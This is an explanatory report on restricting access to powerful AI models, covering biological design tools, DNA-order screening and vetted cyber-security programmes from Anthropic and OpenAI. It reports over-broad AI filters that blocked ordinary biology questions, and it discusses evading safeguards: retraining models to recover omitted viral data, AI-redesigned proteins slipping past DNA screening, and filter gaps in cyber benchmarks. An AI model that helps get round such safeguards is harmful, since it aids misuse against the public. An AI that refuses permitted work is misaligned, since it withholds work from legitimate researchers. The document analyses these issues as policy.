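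From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act bans AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Act regulates companies that supply AI systems and people who use them professionally, so the ban mainly affects nudify apps and general image tools that produce the same kind of images. It will have less effect on a teenager who runs a downloaded model at home, whose conduct is left to criminal law. Operators of nudify apps may also move abroad, as the face search company PimEyes did, though app stores and payment firms in the EU could still refuse to deal with them.

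For images, the case for filtering requests is stronger than the case for keeping a model's weights private. A company that hosts an image tool should refuse to sexualise photographs of real people, whether or not the customer pays, because the harm is severe, the request is usually easy to recognise and few honest users need the feature. Keeping the weights private adds protection only while the model is much easier to use, or makes much more convincing images, than the models people can already download. A developer with such a model has good reason to host it rather than release it, because nobody can recall the images it makes, or the weights once others have copied them. But hosting protects people only if the developer also filters requests, which xAI in effect did not do.

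## Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that scientists use to predict how molecules behave or to propose new ones. They help develop drugs, vaccines and crops, but some could also help a person make a pathogen more dangerous. A pathogen can spread to millions of people, while a cloned voice or faked photograph is usually aimed at one victim, so whether anyone succeeds in misusing these tools matters more than how many people try.

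### What the tools do

Proteins are chains of amino acids. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape a protein folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so Google DeepMind built its AlphaFold models to predict it from the amino acid order. AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. It starts with a scattered cloud of atoms and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement. It improved on earlier methods by at least 50% for interactions between proteins and other kinds of molecule, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*.

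Protein design tools can work in the opposite direction. With ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, a scientist describes part of a protein's shape or function and the model fills in amino acids that may produce it. Other models work with DNA. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, learned to predict the next letter of a genome, as GPT-2 learned to predict the next word of a web page. It can write new sequences and help identify harmful mutations, because it tends to give those mutations a low probability.

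Each tool outputs only a computer file. Someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works, and many designs fail at that point. The successes can be valuable, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that one model produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which revealed a possible route to new therapies.

### Why a daily quota protects little

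Quotas work best against harms that take many uses, such as mass phishing, but an infection can spread without any further use of the software. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infections alone reaches 1,024 people. A quota could prevent this only if it were lower than the number of requests needed for a single success, and providers have no good way to estimate that number. Honest researchers may also need thousands of predictions to compare possible drugs.

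Counting requests can still help a provider notice unusual use. Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed developers and biosecurity experts for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. Several interviewees pointed out that even the number or pattern of a user's queries can reveal something unusual. A provider could then ask the heaviest users for more evidence of who they are.

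Researchers disagree about which kind of misuse is most pressing. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says some tools could make deadlier attacks possible, rather than making existing ones easier for beginners. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers to misuse the most immediate risk, because chatbots and open-source tools can help people search the literature and solve laboratory problems.

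How access should be offered depends on which side is right. A skilled, government-backed team can install a downloaded tool without help, so a developer can slow that team only by withholding the weights. A beginner may give up during installation, and an easy hosted version would remove that obstacle unless the provider checked who was using it.

### AlphaFold 3, from website to download

Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only on a per-use basis, through a free website called AlphaFold Server. Users could make 10 predictions a day, according to an open letter quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Within a week, the team had raised the limit to 20 because of heavy demand, according to boboviz (2024) in *AlphaFold 3*, a thread on a volunteer computing forum.

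The rules also limited what scientists could do with the results. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute that runs a course on the server, says users may not do commercial work with it, train other models on its predictions or use those predictions in software that screens possible drugs. At launch, the server could not predict how a protein would behave in the presence of a potential drug, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

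Each job may contain at most 5,000 tokens, for the purely technical reason that large structures take a lot of computing. Each amino acid counts as one token, as does each atom of a small molecule. Haemoglobin with its four iron-carrying groups uses about 750 tokens, so a typical protein fits easily.

Scientists objected within hours of the announcement. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist in San Francisco, described colleagues emailing each other to ask how DeepMind could make claims that nobody else could test. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter to *Nature*, which had published the paper without its code. They argued that the daily cap kept them from verifying the paper's broad claims or using the model at scale.

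The cap made ordinary checks very slow. A laboratory that wants to measure a model's accuracy to within about three percentage points needs roughly 1,000 test predictions, which takes 100 days at ten a day, or 50 days at 20. Several laboratories could share the work, but none could look at the code to find out why a prediction had failed, or retrain the model to correct it.

DeepMind said that the server balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. According to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason for publishing without the code, but DeepMind never explicitly said so. The restrictions fit the commercial explanation better. A ban on testing potential drugs protects a drug company from competitors, but it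 does little to stop someone from studying a dangerous protein, because the server would still have modelled it.

After the protests, DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3's code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but the weights were available only to universities, non-profits, government bodies and similar organisations, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Applicants had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024).

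| Task | Server, May 2024 | Academic download, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the shape of one protein | Yes | Yes |
| Run 1,000 test predictions | 100 days, later 50 | As fast as the laboratory's hardware allows |
| Predict how a possible new drug binds to a protein | No | Yes |
| Inspect the code | No | Yes |
| Develop a commercial drug | No | No |

The server was better for a biologist who had no suitable hardware and wanted one structure. It mainly hindered people who wanted to test the model or build on it, and science depends heavily on those people. DeepMind uses the approval form that came with the weights to check whether an applicant's work is commercial, which is very little evidence of whether the applicant is dangerous.

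A developer with a real safety reason for hosting could avoid much of this damage by letting journal reviewers run as many tests as they like, giving approved laboratories a higher limit, and keeping old versions available so that others can repeat an experiment exactly. It could also publish the code but withhold the weights. Carter and Butchello note that the code alone may be enough to judge a team's contribution to the field, although anyone who also has the training data and enough computing power can rebuild the model.

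### Leaving viruses out of the training data

EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute tried to limit risk by restricting what their open models learned instead of who could use them. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and publishes the weights of a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. It removed some data on viruses before training ESM3-open. The Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Scientists can therefore inspect ESM3-open and Evo 2, retrain them and run them a million times, none of which AlphaFold Server allowed.

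Later studies found that omitting data from training gives only partial protection, as one would expect from Shevlane's argument against partial disclosure. Researchers restored some of the missing ability by further training a published model on the kind of data its developers had omitted. This takes skill, computing power and suitable data, so omission still hinders beginners, but it hinders competent teams much less.

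It also hurts honest users, since a vaccine researcher needs a model that works well on the same viruses. A hosted service could give that researcher access to the full model and refuse other people.

How long an omission lasts depends partly on who can get the missing data. Nobody can control genomes published years ago, but few groups can produce new laboratory measurements, especially those that link changes in a pathogen to changes in its behaviour. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological tools as a condensed form of the data behind them. Restricting the most sensitive new data could therefore protect more than restricting a model, while leaving most of biology unrestricted.

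### How many tools cause concern

Most biological tools pose little risk. In September 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index to identify the exceptions. The team found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. It rated 13 of them "Red", its highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

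*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. It traces the full set of tools to 76 countries and the 57 advanced ones to 24, so no single government could restrict them all. Many of the tools take only modest computing power to build, so a rule based on a model's size would miss them.

These numbers are limited evidence about marginal risk. The team combined a tool's dangerous capabilities, maturity and availability in one score, so some tools may be in the Red group partly because they are open. The index also covers eight kinds of tool, from vaccine design to laboratory automation. An open tool that predicts how a virus might change is no substitute for one that designs proteins, so opening another Red tool could still add risk even though eight are already open.

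The ratings are a preliminary sorting of the tools and don't measure what a malicious user could achieve. Zakaria recommends urgent testing of the priority tools and more work on threats, costs and benefits. RAND is now building an observatory to track new tools. It plans to publish summaries and share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. This is sensible because a public ranking of the most dangerous tools would also help people who want to misuse them.

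### NTI's proposal for managed access

NTI's framework sorts tools into four risk levels and sets lighter requirements for people who use a tool through an API than for those who download it.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
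| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

To check that a user is legitimate, a provider would verify an email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who must also show a reason for using the tool would need stronger proof of identity, for example a video call or government identification, and some connection to science, such as publications. To verify a specific project, the provider would check grant documents or contact a colleague of the user who knows the plans.

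Carter and Butchello give an example for each level. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules belongs at level 1. AlphaFold 3 closely fits this description, so on safety grounds DeepMind could probably have let everyone download it from the start. A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in a laboratory belongs at level 2. Level 3 includes a model that redesigns a virus doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and level 4 includes one that combines data on dangerous pathogens with new laboratory results.

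A tool's level can rise after its release. One reason the framework gives a model a higher rating is laboratory proof that its novel designs work. According to Park (2026), researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported in *Science* in August 2026 that Evo 1 and Evo 2 can design complete, working viral genomes. The viruses in the earlier demonstration that Zakaria describes infect bacteria, not people, so the result does not show that the models can design a human pathogen. But the result moves the models beyond the untested example at level 2, and their weights were already public by then.

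Carter and Butchello see an API's ease of use as a matter of fairness to scientists who cannot run an open model themselves. But if beginners are the main danger, an easy interface with no checks could be riskier than a file of weights that few people can run. The framework would let anyone use a level 2 tool through an API, so the risk at that level depends heavily on how well the provider monitors requests.

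*Know Your Scientist* (2026) puts more emphasis on such monitoring. It borrows from banks' anti-money-laundering rules. A provider would first verify the scientist and their institution, then compare each sequence the tool generates with known ones and consider its likely function. It would also watch over time for work that does not match the scientist's declared purpose. Like banks, providers need both identity checks and monitoring, because a verified customer may start to misbehave, and a suspicious pattern is of limited use if nobody knows whose it is.

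Vetting users takes money and staff time. Universities build many of these tools, often with short-term staff, so a research group may have nobody left to review applications two years after publication. One small organisation told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and might also have to pay legal fees. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that would host many tools and check users once. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans tiered access for its own platform, and NTI intends to build one as a demonstration.

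Vetting can also keep out good scientists. Checks on institutions and publications favour people at rich, established universities, particularly over those in poorer countries. Some researchers may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their subject could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. A platform run by the US government could put off users elsewhere. A human reviewer with some discretion would help with unusual applicants, but would cost more than an automated check and might be less consistent.

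### What chatbots add

A general chatbot could increase biological risk without designing anything, by explaining methods to someone who lacks training. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested this by giving 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use chatbots, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

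The trial is good evidence that chatbots from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. If the groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers that small, a rough 95% confidence interval puts the success rate with chatbots anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without them to nearly three times that rate. The trial also could not show how chatbots affect people with some training, who may be stuck on one step that a chatbot could explain.

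The models have improved a great deal since then. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and concluded that it could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find anywhere else. Brent and McKelvey had already argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that general models were raising the risk of biological weapons, and called for better tests of whether a model can guide someone through the key steps.

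Anthropic's conclusion does not contradict the trial, because it concerns a newer model and rests on tests of the model's abilities, not of novices in a laboratory. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it had tested Fable 5 or how large the uplift might be, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim. In September the company said it had found cases in which its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* reports that this claim met some scepticism.

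A company deciding what to host should give more weight to the newer assessment. The trial shows that the danger from chatbots was probably small in mid-2025, but it cannot rule out a serious danger now. A trial with 2026 models and more participants, including some with a little laboratory experience, would be more informative than further written tests.

Chatbots may also make the specialised tools easier to use. Zakaria warns that connecting biological tools to a general AI system that can plan and repeat experiments could lower the barriers to misuse. Companies that host such systems therefore have some influence over tools they did not build, because a hosted assistant can refuse to operate an open protein model for someone who asks for something dangerous. That influence will fade if people can download an equally capable assistant.

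### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. At first, OpenAI accepted only business customers in the US. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply, and published prices took effect on 5 October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A subscription does not by itself give access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

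An applicant must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It also needs procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its staff, and a named person responsible for safety. It may give access only to people with an approved need and must remove their access promptly when that need ends. OpenAI's *Request access* also requires the person applying to pass a government ID check. OpenAI therefore relies on customers to supervise their own scientists. That works for a pharmaceutical company, which already has people to do it, but a three-person laboratory may struggle to meet the conditions.

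OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes a separate vetted tier for organisations that want to use the company's general models for biology. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes. It also offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects, such as detecting outbreaks, through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. This is useful because a price set for drug companies would otherwise exclude many public health teams.

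How much a scientist loses by being refused access to GPT-Rosalind depends on how good the alternative is. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4, its general model, on 6 of the 11 tasks in one set of research tasks. The largest gain was on a task that involves designing the materials for a laboratory procedure from start to finish. Refusal may therefore matter little to a scientist who mostly searches the literature, but it could matter a good deal to one who plans experiments.

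Anthropic began with a much blunter restriction, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model so that people in other fields could use Fable sooner. After Anthropic rewrote and retrained the classifier, it diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in tests. By Anthropic's account, then, most of the earlier blocks were on questions it now considers acceptable, such as what a blood test means.

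Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, which Anthropic admits makes it unsuitable for professional biology. These requests are hard to screen because legitimate and harmful work can look the same. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals looser safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but access to Mythos, the strongest of these, has expanded slowly. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, most biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus-class models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. The company had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme for Mythos.

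Vetting users makes more sense for biological design tools than for text generators or voice cloning. A provider can rarely judge a biology request from its wording, so knowing who sent it helps a lot. Relatively few people need a model's full ability in virology, and most of them work for institutions that a provider can contact. Everyone else can still use the model to ask about symptoms or study for an exam.

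### Checking DNA orders

Most scientists who want a new DNA sequence order it from a company that makes DNA. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins before filling it. If nothing dangerous matches, the company usually does only a basic check of the customer. If something does, the company may ask for proof that the customer's institution is genuine and for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello note that these checks go further than those they propose for even the riskiest software, because the DNA company ships a physical material.

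Screening DNA orders is a form of per-use control at a later step. The DNA company keeps its machines, sees every order and can refuse one. Screening applies whether the customer designed the sequence with a hosted model, an open model or no AI, so it can also catch designs from tools that nobody can withdraw. It intrudes less on privacy than a hosted design tool does. A DNA company has to see a sequence to make it, but the host of a design tool could also see every idea that a scientist tried and abandoned.

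Screening was not mandatory in May 2026 and not every company did it, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Someone with bad intentions can look for a company that doesn't screen, so a high average rate of screening protects less than it seems to. Laboratories can also make DNA without an outside company by buying a benchtop machine. Shevlane mentions calls for manufacturers to build in locks that limit what these machines can print. The locks would extend per-use control to equipment the customer owns, though a determined owner could try to remove them.

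AI design tools can also weaken screening. Screening looks for similarity to known sequences, but a design tool can propose a protein with a familiar function and an unfamiliar sequence. Microsoft researchers found that some redesigned proteins got past the screening software then in use, and their work prompted improvements to it. They judged some of their data and tools too risky to publish freely, so they arranged tiered access through an international biosecurity organisation. NTI has since worked on a new screening method and on a standard way for AI tools to label what a new sequence is supposed to do. These labels will help with honest customers, but others can remove or falsify them.

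Screening DNA synthesis could replace restrictions on most biological software. It stops harm at the point where a design becomes a physical object, without preventing anyone from testing a model or reproducing a result. If governments required every DNA company and maker of synthesis machines to screen, developers could reasonably publish more of the tools at NTI's middle levels. They would still have good reason to host the few tools that are best at designing dangerous sequences and to vet their users. That reason is strongest for a tool that can produce sequences screening software misses, because publishing it would make screening less effective for everyone's orders.

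## Models that find and exploit software flaws

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal another customer's records. AI models can now search large programs for these mistakes and write code, called exploits, that takes advantage of them. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from open models in this area as low. Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models they would not offer to the public without strong filters, and both were vetting customers who wanted fewer filters for security work.

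As in biology, the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. But once defenders have fixed a software flaw in every copy of a program, nobody can exploit it again, so a restriction that lasts only a few months can have a permanent benefit.

### Why the same search helps both sides

Defenders and attackers both begin by looking for a mistake in the code and checking whether anyone could exploit it. Many mistakes are harmless, so a working exploit is also the best evidence a researcher can send to the program's maintainers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason.

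Once a model has found a flaw, an attacker needs one exploit and one target that still has the flaw. A defender has to report the flaw to the maintainer, who writes, tests and releases a patch, and then every organisation that runs the program has to install it. Each step can take days or months. Attackers can also study a released patch to locate the flaw, so organisations that install it late may be in more danger for a while than they were before anyone found the flaw.

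If defenders get a strong model six months before attackers have an equal one, attackers can no longer use whatever defenders have repaired by then. A rough formula for the benefit is:

share closed in advance = share found × share patched × share installed

The share found is the percentage of flaws that defenders find first, out of all those an attacker's model would later find. Suppose defenders find 80% of these flaws, maintainers patch half of the ones found, and 70% of users install the patches. The head start then closes 28% of the openings. Finding every flaw would raise that only to 35%, but patching 90% of the flaws found would raise it to about 50%.

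An attacker needs only one flaw, so closing 28% of them can prevent far fewer than 28% of attacks. The head start has a 28% chance of protecting a given user if a program has one serious flaw, but only about a 2% chance if it has three and the chances are independent. A head start therefore helps most with well-maintained software that has few flaws left, and much less with old, neglected systems.

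### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at finding flaws, so that they could scan their own code. The first group in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

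Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the new partners. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Many were vendors whose software other organisations rely on. Choosing vendors makes sense for a small programme because one repair protects every customer who installs it. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

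Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to such tools, about a thousand times as many as had access through Glasswing.

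Maintainers of open-source software are among the hardest defenders to reach, since they often work alone and unpaid on code that large companies use. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure this software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

### How Anthropic counted the flaws

Anthropic reported that Glasswing found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first weeks. In October it reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total, or about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical.

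Anthropic based the figure of 129,000 on 33 survey reports, in which organisations classified their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic expects "the true impact to be at least five times higher", according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). If Glasswing still had about 200 partners, the reports covered one in six, and assuming that the other partners found as much would give roughly that factor of five. They may have found less, because partners with impressive results had more reason to reply. Two partners that scanned the same shared component could also both have counted the same flaw.

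Verification also takes time. *Anthropic Expands Restricted Mythos Access to Roughly 150–200 Organizations*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, gives a figure of about 23,000 candidate flaws in open-source projects by early June. If that is right, the 5,500 that Anthropic had verified four months later were less than a quarter of the candidates. The rest may have been false alarms or still unchecked.

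The number of repairs matters more than either figure. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, which is about 7% of the verified flaws. The real share is probably higher, because fewer than half of the organisations reported how many flaws they had patched, and one patch can repair several. But even if the true share were three times as high, about four in five flaws would still have been unpatched.

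Security specialists had warned about this in June. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular expected slow patching to produce "a giant backlog full of good intentions", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told IT Brew, in *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, that critical infrastructure providers find patching especially difficult. For example, a water company may be unable to switch off its control system for an afternoon to install an update. Ji also questioned how much organisations with few resources would benefit.

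AI can write patches too, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos for this. Someone still has to review the patches, because a badly written one can introduce a new flaw.

According to The Hacker News, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had so far exploited only two. Defenders may have patched the rest in time, attackers may have had easier flaws to use, or the attacks may not have been noticed yet. Comparing these 300 flaws with similar ones that people found without AI over the same months would help distinguish between these explanations.

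### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic also ran a smaller scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. On 6 October 2026 the company merged Glasswing into this programme and created three tiers of access.

Anyone may ask Anthropic's public models to review code, repair known flaws and look for new ones in the user's own source code. The filters mostly interrupt later steps, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable or taking malware apart to see how it works. Restricting those steps is reasonable because a model can't verify who owns a piece of code, and many other systems may run the same open-source library. But the restriction also makes it harder to give maintainers who receive hundreds of reports the proof they want of which ones matter.

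| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
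| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The table is based on the rules as of early December. Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have basic protections, including logins that need more than a password. Red Team Access also requires devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff. A testing firm must supply evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently discovered. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and has a recent client reference or similar document.

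Requiring accreditation makes it less likely that an applicant is a criminal, and requiring controlled devices makes it less likely that a criminal will steal an honest tester's account. Anthropic also requires customers to replace API keys, the long passwords that software uses to connect, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will not accept API keys for Defense Access.

No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, knocking services offline by flooding them with traffic, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Automatic blocks still apply to Red Team customers who try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the filters on biology.

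Anthropic lists five factors that may lead it to refuse an organisation:

- its main business is not defence
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does
- it operates somewhere with a high risk that others could divert its access or that a government could compel it to share it
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
- it has applied for a tier whose requirements it does not meet

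The third factor puts honest defenders at a disadvantage in countries with intrusive governments. A hospital there runs much of the same software as a hospital in Canada and may face the same criminals, but it is less likely to get the tools. Anthropic can't solve this by checking the hospital more carefully, because the danger is what the government could force the hospital to do.

Anthropic reviews each applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. In June, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. This exemption is generous, because Anthropic chose them for the importance of their code, while new applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and that Red Team Access is not enough. Anthropic tells other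 infrastructure operators that Defense Access suits most of them.

### Fifty trials at each level

Anthropic tested the new tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. The model had five attempts at each challenge under each of three settings.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
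| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Without safeguards, the model succeeds 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat. Red Team customers got the model's full ability, with a 68% success rate. For Defense Access, the filters cut successes from 34 to 4, an 88% reduction.

The results suggest that the filters can detect these operations and that Anthropic can adjust the filters by customer. They reveal less about how well the filters separate attack from defence, because every trial was a simulated operation. A filter that blocked every message containing the word "exploit" might also have blocked all 50 trials for unapproved users. To measure precision, Anthropic would have to run ordinary defensive work through the same settings and count how much of it the filters stopped.

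If the four successes under Defense Access all came from one challenge, the filters have a gap that someone could find by trying a few kinds of task. If they were spread randomly across challenges, any task would have about an 8% chance of getting through on each attempt, and a user who tried five times would succeed about a third of the time. A single gap would be easier to fix. In both cases, an account with dozens of blocked requests should attract attention, so the filters work better with monitoring than these percentages suggest. Determined attackers would also try to disguise their requests, which a benchmark's standard prompts may not reproduce.

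The Hacker News quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the evaluations "give us confidence" that it can safely offer advanced abilities to more defenders. That confidence also requires evidence that the vetting works, which the trials did not test. Suppose 2,000 firms apply for Red Team Access and ten of them are fronts for criminals. If the vetting catches eight, two criminal groups get a model that completes about two-thirds of these operations without being blocked. If it catches only five, five groups get it.

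Anthropic could test its vetting by hiring people to apply with fake companies and forged evidence, then publishing how many of these applications its reviewers approved. It could also ask an outside team to audit a random sample of accepted applications a few months later.

The results support different levels of vetting for the two lower tiers. Anthropic can tolerate some mistakes when it admits people to Defense Access because the filters still stop most of an operation, so a quick identity check that lets in many more defenders is a sensible trade-off. For Red Team Access, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on choosing the right customers and watching what they do.

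### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. On 7 May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Customers may use these models only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

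OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced two tiers in August and argued that trusted defenders should have the strongest tools before attackers use AI at scale. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers specialist models for finding flaws and testing exploits (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*).

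Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for approved defenders, only slightly loosens the limits on advanced security work. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model answered 1.5% of advanced security requests, the same model with Daybreak Blue answered about 2%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. Anthropic's Defense Access filters were also strict, blocking 46 of 50 trials, but the two companies' tests are too different to show which tier is more permissive. Some researchers say Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

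On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship GPT-6 Astra trained to find software flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them. The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. At first only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it, and OpenAI planned to extend access to the rest of that tier over the following weeks.

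OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most security tasks, even those that Astra does not refuse, so the specialist model is more capable as well as less likely to refuse. Anthropic's programme, by contrast, mainly changes the filters around models that it also sells to the public or, in the case of Mythos, shares with Fable. A criminal who got into Daybreak Red would gain more than one who removed the refusals from the public Astra model. This makes good vetting more valuable, but it also means that honest defenders who don't get in lose more.

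Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Firefox was already among the most closely examined programs in the world, and earlier AI models had searched it too. Giving defenders early access to one model therefore doesn't make software safe from the next. Defenders need early access to each new generation for as long as new models keep finding flaws that older ones missed.

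OpenAI also worked on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, and notes that independent verification of OpenAI's results is limited. Press accounts differ on what the 948 were and on how many of the flaws OpenAI found had been fixed. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch described the 948 as potential issues with patches prepared, and CyberScoop reported that all the flaws OpenAI found had been repaired. Help Net Security, however, writes that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

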